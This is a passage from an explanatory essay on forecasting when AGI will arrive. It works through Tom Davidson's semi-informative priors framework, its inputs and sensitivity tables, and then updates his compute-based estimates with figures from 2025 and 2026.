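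The starting date is also open to choice. Alexander calls 2019 somewhat arbitrary and mentions 2017 as an alternative, which would give a median of nine more years and an 18% chance that the trend ends within two. Counting from the revival of neural networks in 2012 would give a median of 14 more years. We also know something about the trend's time scales, because it depends on money, chips and electricity, and spending can't keep multiplying indefinitely in an economy that grows by a few per cent a year. As Alexander says, a forecaster who knows the plans for new data centres can do better than the Lindy effect.

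His argument works best against someone who admits to having no model of AI progress but is still confident that it is about to stop. That person has no good reason to give a probability far above 22%.

### Is this a special time?

The essayist Freddie deBoer uses the Copernican principle to reject all such expectations. *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (Alexander, 2024) quotes his argument at length. DeBoer supposes that humans will exist for a total of 300,000 years, of which a long life covers about 100. He asks how likely it is that the most important period in history overlaps with your lifetime, and suspects that people who believe it does want to feel important. He calculates that a lifetime is 0.33% of human history, but the correct figure is 0.033%, which would make his case look even stronger.

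Alexander replies that this calculation is right only for events that are equally likely in every year, such as asteroid strikes. For the birth of the greatest playwright, he would count people instead, and about 7% of all humans who have ever lived are alive today. New technologies depend on earlier ones, so for those he would count technological and economic progress. World output has roughly tripled in deBoer's lifetime. If every doubling of output counts equally, about 20% of all economic growth has happened in that time. A similar estimate from productivity gives about 15%.

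Alexander settles on a 15% chance that the most important advance so far falls within deBoer's lifetime. There have been two changes on a larger scale, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, so he doubles the figure to get roughly a 30% chance of another in a lifetime.

This answers deBoer, because a new weapon or machine was less likely to appear in 184,000 BC than in the twentieth century. The 30% estimate is much less reliable, because it comes from two past events and a rough reading of growth figures. Alexander says that framing the question differently could change his results by a factor of two or three. The estimate is also for an economic upheaval, which AGI might or might not cause. As with Turchin's researchers, most of the difference between 0.033% and 30% comes from the choice of what to count.

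Alexander adds that evidence should easily override this kind of prior. For example, only about one person in 2,000 is born in Los Angeles, but a newborn who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward would have no reason to keep doubting that they were born there.

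## How do semi-informative priors work?

Davidson keeps Laplace's method of updating on failed trials but lets the forecaster choose the starting chance of success, to avoid the early optimism of Laplace's rule. He calls the result a semi-informative prior because it uses some background knowledge but nothing about how AI systems work.

### The four inputs

A forecaster has to settle four things before the calculation can start. Laplace's rule amounts to one particular choice of all four.

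| Input | Meaning | Laplace's rule | Davidson's central case with yearly trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | Chance of success on the first trial, before any failures | 1/2 | 1/300 |
| Virtual successes | How firmly the forecaster holds to that first estimate as failures accumulate | 1 | 1 |
| Regime start-time | Date from which failures begin to count | 1956 | 1956 |
| Trial definition | Amount of effort that counts as one attempt | One calendar year | One calendar year |

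As in Laplace's calculation, every trial has the same unknown chance of success, *p*. In place of the uniform prior, Davidson uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 that includes both the uniform and the Jeffreys prior. Two numbers fix its shape, and they act as virtual successes (*v*) and virtual failures (*f*). The first-trial probability is the share of virtual observations that are successes, *v*/(*v* + *f*). Each real failure adds one to the failures, so after *n* of them the expected value of *p*, written E(p), is

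E(p) = v/(v + f + n)

If we write the first-trial probability as 1/*N*, then *v* + *f* equals *vN*, and dividing through by *v* gives

E(p) = 1/(N + n/v)

This is the probability that the next trial succeeds. When *N* is 2 and *v* is 1, it reduces to Laplace's 1/(*n* + 2).

With one virtual success, the next trial fails with probability (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*). To get the chance that the next *m* trials all fail, multiply *m* such fractions together. Each denominator cancels the following numerator, which leaves

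P(no success in m more trials) = (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1)

### The central case

Davidson's central first-trial probability is 1/300 a year. After 64 failures, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/364, or just under 0.3%. The chance of no AGI in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 363/379, so the chance of AGI by then is 4.2%, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule.

After 70 failures, the chance of no AGI from 2027 to 2036 is 369/379, so the chance of AGI in that period is 2.6%. Nearly all of the drop from 4.2% comes from the shorter window, since 64 failures and a ten-year window would give 2.7%.

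With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/*N*, the chance of success within the first *N* − 1 trials is exactly 50%. A forecaster in 1956 who used a first-trial probability of 1/300 would therefore have put the median wait at 299 years. After 70 years of failure, the median wait is another 369 years.

(An explanation of the framework, Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), gives the first-trial probability as 4%. That is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have produced about 15%.)

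Davidson chose 2036 so that he could compare his estimate with an earlier forecast. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years above 10%. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so his forecast doesn't concern quite the same event as Davidson's, which is about AGI.

### Why decades of failure change so little

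Suppose you arrive in a country you know little about and it stays dry for ten days. If you began by giving rain a 1/2 chance each day, your estimate falls to 1/12. If you began at 1/50, it falls only to 1/60, because you already expected ten dry days.

In the central case, 64 years of failure to build AGI had an 82% chance of happening (299/363), so they are hardly surprising. They lower the chance of success in the next 16 years from 5.1%, before anyone had tried, to 4.2%. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures had only a 1.5% chance of happening, and they lower the 16-year figure from 94% to 20%.

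This limits the common sceptical argument that AGI can't be close because people have promised it for decades. Past failures do count against confident short forecasts. With yearly trials from 1956 and one virtual success, they keep the chance of AGI by 2036 to at most about 20%, however easy AGI looked at the start. But past failures alone can't bring the chance close to zero. In this version of the framework, a forecaster who gives 1% must have started with a first-trial probability of about 1/1,500. That forecaster would have said in 1956 that AGI would probably take about 1,500 years, and needs a reason for that view that doesn't depend on the failures since.

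### How much each input matters

The first-trial probability matters most. The right-hand column below repeats Davidson's calculation with 70 failures.

| First-trial probability | AGI by the end of 2036, from 2021 | AGI by the end of 2036, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/200 | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/500 | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
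| 1/2000 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Halving the first-trial probability nearly halves the forecast at the bottom of the table but makes less difference at the top, because a higher starting chance also means a larger downward correction for the failures. Davidson favours a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, based on comparisons with other technologies and with mathematical conjectures. He considers all of these comparisons fairly weak, and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

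The number of virtual successes represents how confident you are in your starting estimate. You would give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin you know is fair and to one you know nothing about, but ten tails in a row should change your mind only about the unknown coin. The more virtual successes you use, the more you treat AGI like the fair coin. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the work for Davidson, linked this input to reference classes. You could be confident in the starting estimate and use more virtual successes if AGI clearly belonged to one class of projects that were all about equally hard, but you should use fewer if it resembles several classes that differ widely.

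If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a century passes without success, the estimate for the next year falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/1,100 with 0.1, and 1/110 with ten. Davidson thinks the estimate falls far too much with 0.1, since several decades of failure aren't very surprising if the yearly chance is 1/100. He thinks it falls too little with ten, since a full century of failure has only about a 37% chance at that rate. He settles on values between 0.5 and 1.

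| First-trial probability | 0.1 virtual successes | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 2.0% | 6.4% | 8.9% | 11% | 14% |
| 1/300 | 1.6% | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

(These are 2021 figures for AGI by the end of 2036.)

Even the modest differences between the results for 0.5 and 1 virtual successes probably overstate how much the choice matters. Suppose you think AGI had about an even chance of arriving within a century of the first attempts. With one virtual success, that implies a first-trial probability of 1/100 and an 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. With half a virtual success, the same even chance requires a first-trial probability close to 1/50, which gives 8.0% by 2036.

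The natural choice for the regime start-time is 1956, but it isn't the only one. Someone might choose 2000, because around then a billion dollars could first buy roughly as much computing power as a human brain may use, and argue that earlier attempts could not have succeeded. Someone might instead choose 1650, around when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols, or 5000 BC, since people have been trying to save themselves work since at least then.

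| First-trial probability | 2000 | 1956 | 1650 | 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

The last column gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as 2020, which is silly. Davidson therefore weights each year in proportion to world economic growth in that year, scaled so that the years from 1956 to 2020 average one trial each. The nearly seven thousand years before 1956 then count as only 220 trials, and the central forecast becomes 2.7%. Weighting by population gives 168 trials and 2.9%. Weighting by growth in French income per head, a rough measure of technological progress, gives 139 trials and 3.1%. With these weightings, a very early start-time lowers the central forecast by between a quarter and just over a third.

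A lower first-trial probability can also reproduce any effect of an early start-time. With one virtual success, a forecaster who starts in 5000 BC with a first-trial probability of 1/80 and counts 220 failures by 1956 has the same beliefs at that point as one who starts in 1956 at 1/300.

The remaining input, the definition of a trial, affects the forecast more. Counting trials by growth in research effort instead of by years raises the central 2021 forecast to 8%, and counting them by growth in computation raises it to 15%.

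### If AGI needs several things at once

Under the basic framework, AGI is more likely to arrive in the first year of research than in any later year. This is wrong because a system that can do virtually any cognitive task needs many abilities, and researchers had no realistic chance of producing all of them by 1957.

Davidson's conjunctive model addresses this by splitting AGI into several independent requirements. Each has its own first-trial probability and its own series of trials, and AGI arrives when the last requirement is met. The chance of AGI within some period is the product of the chances of meeting each requirement in that period.

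To compare this with the basic framework, he chooses the inputs so that both give about a 25% chance of AGI within the first 100 years. These inputs are 1/300 for a single requirement and 1/100 each for two requirements.

| | One requirement | Two requirements |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within 1 year of 1956 | 0.33% | 0.01% |
| Within 10 years | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Within 64 years | 18% | 15% |
| Within 100 years | 25% | 25% |
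| 2021–2036, if none by the end of 2020 | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| 2027–2036, if none by the end of 2026 | 2.6% | 3.4% |

The early chances fall sharply, because having everything in place after one year requires two unlikely successes in that year. The total for the century is the same, so the later chances rise slightly to make up the difference. With 100 requirements, the 2021 forecast rises to 6.9%.

Adding requirements for AGI moves the forecast earlier, partly because the comparison fixes the 100-year total. A forecaster who thinks the extra requirements make AGI harder overall should lower that total too, and Davidson says he had already allowed for this in choosing 1/300. The other reason is that the model includes only the information that at least one requirement is still unmet. After 64 years, it is quite possible that only one is left.

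If you know that several requirements are still unmet, the forecast falls sharply. Suppose each requirement starts at Laplace's generous probability of 1/2 and is still unmet after 64 years of effort. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20% if one requirement is left, 4% if two are left, and 0.8% if three are left. This is the most direct way to reach a very low forecast, but it requires a judgement about the state of AI research, which Davidson's thought experiment rules out. It also depends heavily on the assumption that the requirements are independent. Under that assumption, having met 997 of 1,000 requirements would not raise the model's probability of meeting the last three. If one advance can meet several requirements together, multiplying their separate chances makes AGI look too unlikely.

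He also tried a sequential model, in which researchers must finish one step before starting the next. In this model, the yearly chance of AGI stays low for longer early on. With ten steps, it overtakes the basic framework's yearly chance after about 50 years, and the two then stay within roughly a factor of two of each other. This again assumes a 100-year total and no knowledge of how many steps remain.

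### Is research a series of coin flips?

The most common objection is that research doesn't consist of independent attempts with a constant chance of success. Nobody in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb, no matter how many people tried or for how long. By the 1870s inventors had electric generators, good vacuum pumps and several earlier bulbs to learn from, and somebody was likely to succeed soon. On this view, the chance of an invention stays near zero until its prerequisites exist and then climbs steeply, so early failures are almost no evidence about the chance of success in later years.

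Some research does look like a series of trials, each with the same small chance of success. Thomas Edison's team, for example, tried thousands of plant fibres as filaments. But that search took a few years, near the end of a history of electric lighting that began early in the nineteenth century. It supports assuming a constant chance of success over a short stretch of work, but the framework needs that assumption to hold for much longer.

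Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic. You can soften it by starting the count later. If you think AGI had no chance in the first ten years, you can start from 1966, though the real chance would have risen gradually instead of jumping from zero. You can also switch to the conjunctive or sequential model, where the early chances are tiny.

His main reply, in Appendix 12 of his report, is that the forecast doesn't need the trials at all. Before any failures, the four inputs imply a curve for how long AGI will take, which statisticians call a beta-geometric distribution. With one virtual success, the chance that AGI first arrives on trial *n* is

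P(n) = (N − 1)/[(N + n − 2)(N + n − 1)]

For *N* = 300, this gives 0.33% for the first year, 0.19% for the hundredth and 0.08% for the three-hundredth. You can accept the curve as a statement of belief about the total time needed, without assuming that each year is a random trial. The main question is then whether another reasonable curve would give a very different answer.

He argues that it wouldn't, as long as the forecaster keeps the same view of how hard AGI looked at the start and how much to learn from failure. If the curve were flat at 1/300 a year, the 2021 forecast would be 5.3% instead of 4.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the gap is larger, 16% against 8.9%. He expects other reasonable curves to change the result by less than a factor of two. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive, and he lists about a dozen distributions he hasn't tested, including the log-normal.

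This deals with the complaint about coin flips better than with the point about light bulbs. Someone who believes AGI has prerequisites may say that the years around 2030 are special because the necessary computers and methods now exist, or that they are hopeless because something essential is still missing. Either belief would produce a curve that rises sharply at a particular point. Davidson excludes such curves because nobody in 1956 could have picked out 2020–2036 in advance. That is true, but a forecaster today can see some of the prerequisites, and the only reason to ignore them is to find out what the forecast would be without them.

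The economist Robin Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions up front, with papers that make readers dig for them. His concern is fair here. The assumption of a constant chance of success is easy to find and criticize, but changing it makes only a moderate difference. The comparisons with the conjunctive and sequential models depend more on holding the 100-year total fixed, which is easier to overlook.

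### What the framework cannot express

Some beliefs about AGI don't fit the framework whatever inputs you choose, such as belief in an end-point, a date or amount of effort by which AGI will almost certainly exist. The beta-geometric curve has a long tail, so it can put little probability after some date only by putting a lot in the early years. If you assume one virtual success and are 90% sure that AGI takes no more than 100 years of research, the framework gives an even chance of AGI within the first 11 years. If you are 95% sure, it gives an even chance within about five. Davidson recommends a different distribution for anyone who believes in an end-point, such as one that spreads probability evenly between the earliest and latest plausible values.

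The framework also can't account for how close AI research is to AGI. A forecaster can't include the belief that research is two-thirds of the way there, that present systems lack only one or two abilities, or that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070. This makes the framework a poor tool where progress is easy to measure or where success has obvious precursors. You wouldn't use it to predict when people will found a large settlement on Mars, because you would see the preparations years ahead.

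The same gap makes the near-term forecasts too high. In 2021 AI systems were well short of AGI, and many people thought they could rule it out for the next few years. Davidson calculated that someone who could rule it out through 2025 should cut his overall forecast for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

The inputs also depend only loosely on the definition of AGI. A slightly easier goal should have a slightly higher first-trial probability, but a judgement like "somewhere between 1/1000 and 1/100" is too rough to reflect the difference. Larger differences between goals can still affect the result. For example, the framework can give alchemists lower odds than AI researchers, because people have tried to turn lead into gold for far longer, no serious science now works on it, and a forecaster may think it more likely to be impossible.

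### The overall result in 2021

Davidson's main forecast combines versions of the framework that count years, research effort or computation, and includes some chance that AGI is impossible. He sets the starting weights by intuition, then adjusts them for how well each version predicted that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2020.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, for yearly trials | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
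| Weight on a late start-time | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Starting weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by the end of 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by the end of 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

According to Epoch AI, the central version gives a 10% chance of AGI by around 2044, about 11% by 2050, and 50% only after 2100.

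The low and high columns combine cautious and bold assumptions, respectively, on several separate questions. Davidson therefore considers both quite extreme, and they don't form a confidence interval in the usual sense. The decades of failure did little to lower the low forecast of 1%, since a forecaster who started at 1/1000 expected them. Davidson stresses that other people using the same framework would reach other answers, and Open Philanthropy published an interactive tool that lets readers enter their own inputs.

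Counting trials only by year gave 4.2%. The central forecast is nearly twice that because the number of AI researchers and the computation they use were both growing fast, so counting trials by either one puts more of them into the years before 2036.

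## Should effort be counted in years, researchers or compute?

When each calendar year is one trial, 1960 counts as much as 2020, no matter how many people worked on AI in either year. Davidson therefore repeats his calculation with effort measured by the total number of researcher-years so far, and again with the most compute used to train a single AI system. Both measures were growing fast in 2021, so more trials fall before the end of 2036, and his central forecast rises from 4% to 8% with researcher-years or 15% with compute.

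### Why a trial is a 1% increase

Davidson counts each 1% rise in a field's total researcher-years as one trial, rather than counting each researcher-year. A trial therefore takes 100 researcher-years when the field has accumulated 10,000, and 10,000 when it has accumulated a million. He prefers percentages because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI requires.

He connects this choice to a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

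Ȧ = δLA^φ

Here *A* is the level of AI technology, Ȧ is the speed at which it rises, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and negative if they make researchers less productive, perhaps because the easy ideas have already been found.

If φ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the percentage growth rate of technology. In the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology kept growing at a roughly constant rate, so Jones argued that φ must be below 1. In that case you can divide both sides by A^φ and add up the progress over time. With *R* for total researcher-years, and leaving aside the small starting level of technology, the result is

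A^(1 − φ) = (1 − φ)δR

so *A* is proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)). A 1% rise in *R* then always raises *A* by about the same percentage, which is 1% if φ is 0, 2% if φ is 0.5, and 0.5% if φ is −1.

Davidson also assumes that every 1% rise in *A* has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. It follows that every 1% rise in *R* does too. He acknowledges that this assumption is not trivial, since someone could instead assign equal chances to equal absolute increases in *A*. He defends it by arguing that each 1% improvement seems to bring a similar amount of qualitative progress. That is hard to check because nobody has a scale for measuring *A*.

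### From 4% to 8%

If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, every year eventually contains the same number of trials. Growth of 4.3% a year gives about four trials a year, and growth of 11% gives about ten. Counting years is therefore a fair substitute for counting researchers as long as the field grows at an ordinary pace.

Davidson takes 4.3% as the ordinary pace, which is the average growth of the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014, as estimated by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. He sets the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% would get the same forecast as before, starting from 1/300 in the first year. The chance is then roughly 1 in 1,300 for each 1% rise.

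For the actual growth of AI research he uses 11%, because Stanford's AI Index reported in 2019 that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades. One year at 11% contains as many trials as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 years to the end of 2020 then count as 159 ordinary years, and the next 16 count as 40. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is

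40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8%

The number of trials has increased 2.5-fold but the forecast has only doubled, because faster growth also means more failures in the past. With steady growth since 1956, the forecast cannot exceed 16/80, or 20%, however fast the growth, and 20% is almost exactly Laplace's figure.

| How effort is counted | First-trial probability of 1/1000 for an ordinary year | 1/300 | 1/100 |
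|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% |
| Researchers, growing 3% a year | 1.1% | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| Researchers, growing 7% a year | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11% |
| Researchers, growing 11% a year | 3.3% | 7.9% | 13% |
| Researchers, growing 16% a year | 4.4% | 9.7% | 15% |
| Researchers, growing 21% a year | 5.3% | 11% | 16% |

(These are Davidson's 2021 figures for AGI by the end of 2036.)

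If growth has stayed at 11%, repeating the central calculation after 70 years of failure gives 5.0% for 2027 to 2036.

Both growth rates are uncertain. Davidson's sources give head counts of AI researchers for particular dates, or the growth in conference attendance and papers, so the growth in the number of researchers has to be inferred, and the estimates range from 3% to 21%. The ordinary rate is also debatable, because some research fields have grown at 8.6% a year. Using that as the benchmark lowers the 2021 forecast from 8% to 5.1%.

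Turchin's argument from sampling a random researcher also counts research effort, yet it gives at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2036. It implies that each 1% rise in total research has about a 1 in 100 chance of producing AGI, which is 13 times Davidson's starting figure. Turchin's number comes from the sampling assumption alone, while Davidson based his on a judgement about how hard AGI looked in 1956.

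### Pricing compute in researchers

For compute, Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the size of the largest training run so far. A training run is the computation that fits an AI system to its data, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model with the largest training run as of September 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost around $4.6 million to train. Davidson uses the same equation as before, replacing the number of researchers with the growth of the largest run.

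He then needs a chance of success per trial, and one way to get it is to compare the value of compute with that of research. He defines *X* as the number of doublings of the largest training run that have the same chance of producing AGI as one doubling of total researcher-years. He estimates *X* from OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, 44-fold in seven years. A 44-fold saving is about 5.5 doublings. Total research roughly doubled in those seven years if it grew at 11% a year, so *X* is about 5.5, which he rounds to 5. The true value may be higher, since researchers also contribute in ways that this test doesn't measure.

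The count starts from the amount of compute that $1 could buy in 1956. By 2020, the price of compute had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude and spending on the largest run had risen by nearly seven, so the compute used in the largest run had grown by almost 18 orders of magnitude. With *X* at 5, each tenfold increase in compute counts as about 11 ordinary years of research.

Davidson assumed that compute would become another 100 times cheaper by 2036. He then considered a conservative path, on which the largest run costs $100 million by 2036, and an aggressive one, on which it costs $100 billion. (The heading of his table for the aggressive path gives $100 million by mistake.)

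| First-trial probability for an ordinary year | Spending by 2036 | X = 1 | X = 5 | X = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | $100 million | 15% | 11% | 8.7% |
| 1/100 | $100 billion | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| 1/300 | $100 million | 13% | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| 1/300 | $100 billion | 22% | 13% | 8.1% |
| 1/3000 | $100 million | 4.4% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 1/3000 | $100 billion | 8.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |

A forecaster who starts at 1/3000 gets a probability of only 0.5% by counting years but could reach 8% by counting compute. Reaching 8% requires both high spending and a belief that doubling the compute used in the largest training run counts as much as doubling all the research ever done.

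### Three biological models

The central inputs, 1/300 and an exchange rate of 5, give just under 10% when Davidson averages the two spending paths. He gets 15% by averaging this with three biology-based models, which rely on an estimate that matching the human brain takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

At about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years. One model gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the time the largest run reaches that size. It counts failures from 1956 and gives a probability of 12%. Another puts the even chance at 10⁴¹ FLOP, an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. It starts counting failures only at 10²¹ FLOP, enough to run a brain-sized system for two weeks, on the assumption that developers would need at least that long to find the bugs. The second model assumes that AGI is much harder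 but gives a higher probability, 17%, because it leaves out almost all the failures since 1956.

The remaining model is log-uniform, meaning it gives every order of magnitude the same probability. Davidson sets aside 20% for the possibility that AGI takes more than 10⁴¹ FLOP and spreads the other 80% evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹, so each gets 4%.

GPT-3 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude into this range, which accounts for 10% of the probability and leaves 90%. The conservative path adds 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2036, so the chance of AGI is (3.3 × 4%)/90%, or about 15%. The aggressive path gives 29%, and the average of the two is 22%.

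In the log-uniform model, unlike in the rest of the framework, each tenfold increase in compute that fails to produce AGI makes success at the next one more likely, because the same 4% becomes a larger share of the remaining probability. This suits someone who is fairly confident that 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough. But that upper limit is only as reliable as the biology behind it, and lowering it to 10³⁵ would raise the chance for each tenfold increase from 4% to 5.7%.

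### Sixteen years of growth in five

The conservative path reaches a training run of about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2036. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers had therefore covered nearly all of the path's growth about 11 years early.

The path's largest error was in spending, even though Davidson had called it conservative and pointed out that spending on the largest runs rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, nearly five times what the path allowed for 2036. Compute also became cheaper faster than Davidson assumed. His 100-fold fall in price over 16 years is equivalent to about 33% more compute per dollar each year, while Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI estimate of 49% a year since 2023.

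The Grok 4 figures are rough because they depend on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. Companies may also have carried out larger runs without disclosing their size. Neither problem changes the log-uniform model's estimate much. Grok 4 was 5.7 orders of magnitude into the range, which leaves 77% of the probability, so the chance of AGI within the next tenfold increase is 4/77, or 5.2%. If someone has already done an undisclosed run ten times as large, the chance is 5.5%.

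Before GPT-3's successors, the corresponding figure was 4.4%. Under the log-uniform model, the 1,700-fold increase in compute from GPT-3 to Grok 4 had about a 14% chance of producing AGI, so it isn't very surprising that it didn't. That failure raises the chance that AGI needs more than 10⁴¹ FLOP from 22% to 26%. If we count years instead, six more years without AGI were 98% likely, compared with 86% under the log-uniform model, so the record since 2020 favours counting years, but only by about 1.15 to 1.

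It would be a mistake to extend the recent growth of compute to 2036. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Ten more years at that rate, with compute per dollar rising by 49% a year, would lead to a training run costing about $89 trillion, most of the world's annual output. There are also signs of a slowdown. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, which developers can't lengthen indefinitely.

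If the largest run instead grew 2.5-fold a year for ten years from the level of Grok 4, it would use about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP and cost about $87 billion, close to Davidson's aggressive figure. The right-hand columns below repeat his four compute calculations on that assumption.

| Compute model | AGI by the end of 2036, from 2021 | AGI within the next tenfold increase after Grok 4 | AGI by the end of 2036, from 2027 |
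|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate of 5, starting from 1/300 | 10% | 2.0% | 8% |
| Even chance by 10²⁴ FLOP | 12% | 2.5% | 9% |
| Even chance by 10⁴¹ FLOP | 17% | 3.7% | 13% |
| Log-uniform | 22% | 5.2% | 21% |
| Average | 15% | 3.4% | 13% |

The compute-based forecast has thus fallen only slightly, although six fewer years remain. The forecast based on years fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. The difference is almost entirely due to the compute-based forecast's assumption that spending will approach $100 billion, so a forecaster who expects investors to lose patience should use a lower number.

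### Which unit to trust

Counting years requires the least knowledge, but it ignores changes in effort that even Davidson's isolated forecaster would hear about in the annual reports. Researcher-years are the most natural measure of effort because research produces new technology, but the data are poor and the unit is changing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, has recently been doubling roughly every month. A researcher who can hand experiments to software may get much more done in a year than one could in 2019, and a head count would not reflect this.

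Compute is easier to measure, but the largest run is an imperfect guide to total effort. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than its predecessor GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. By Davidson's definition, GPT-5 added no trials. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4, the largest run on record, was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute that goes into AI research, but thought it too hard to measure. Measuring it may be getting easier, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models).

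A more basic objection is that compute trials bring in technical knowledge that the thought experiment was meant to exclude. Someone isolated since 1956 would know how much compute AI research had used, but not about ImageNet or that bigger training runs tend to produce better systems. Davidson concedes that his rules don't strictly allow his estimate of *X* and that the biological models depart somewhat from the spirit of the exercise. He includes them because they give broadly similar answers.

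This objection correctly describes the kind of evidence compute trials use, but it isn't a reason to discard them. A forecaster who wants a pure outside view should base the prior on years and researchers, and save compute for when they update on what is known about AI. If the prior already includes compute, the forecaster shouldn't count its growth again in that update.

The new units imply more past failures, which also makes some of Davidson's other choices matter more. Using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the researcher forecast from 8% to 6%, while counting failures only from 2000 raises it from 8% to 10%. With his most optimistic inputs for researchers, the forecast is 15%, and the first change lowers it to 9% while the second raises it to 25%.

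Davidson weights the three units equally, which gives about an 8% probability of AGI by 2036. With the updated figures of 2.6%, 5.0% and 13%, equal weights give about 7% for 2027 to 2036. He recommends giving more weight to years if your first-trial probability already allows for fast growth. For example, someone who chose 1/300 by considering technologies whose research workforces also grew 11% a year would count that growth twice if they then measured effort in researchers.

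## How long have ambitious technologies taken to build?

Whether Davidson counts years, researchers or compute, his forecast starts from a judgement about how hard AGI looked in 1956. His central figure, a 1 in 300 chance in the first year, draws on four reference classes. Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, his summary of the work, explains that he chose some classes that suggest high probabilities and some that suggest low ones, to avoid relying on one favoured class. One class is mathematical conjectures. The other three are kinds of technology: those that a serious scientific field set out to build, those that scientists are trying to build now, and those that transformed work and society.

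### Eleven successes

Davidson thinks the most relevant of the four reference classes is technologies that a serious field set out to build. A technology must look feasible to qualify, by which he means that a large share of experts think it will be possible eventually and a reasonable share think it may be possible within decades. He includes AGI because AI researchers have aimed at it since the Dartmouth workshop and some forty organisations were working on it when he wrote.

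It is less clear that AGI always belonged among goals that experts considered feasible. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in the Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* that building human-level AGI has moved on from "far-fetched speculation" over the last decade. If that was the general view before, AGI spent most of its history among goals that few experts thought feasible, and such goals probably have a worse record of success.

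Davidson's supplement *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* lists advances that show how far research can get in a few decades.

| Advance | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1930: strong nuclear force unknown | 1945: first bomb | 15 |
| Role of DNA | 1927: nobody knows that DNA carries genetic information | 1957: biologists understand how DNA, RNA and proteins are related | 30 |
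| Antibiotics | 1900: mostly folk remedies | 1962: most of today's classes on the market | 62 |
| Flight | 1900: no sustained powered flight | 1969: Moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 |
| Computers and the internet | 1945: first general-purpose digital computer | 2015: three billion internet users | 70 |
| Particle physics | 1895: electron unknown | 1970: standard model complete | 75 |
| Electrification of the US and Britain | 1880 | 1960 | 80 |
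| Periodic table | 1789: Lavoisier defines an element | 1871: Mendeleev's table | 82 |
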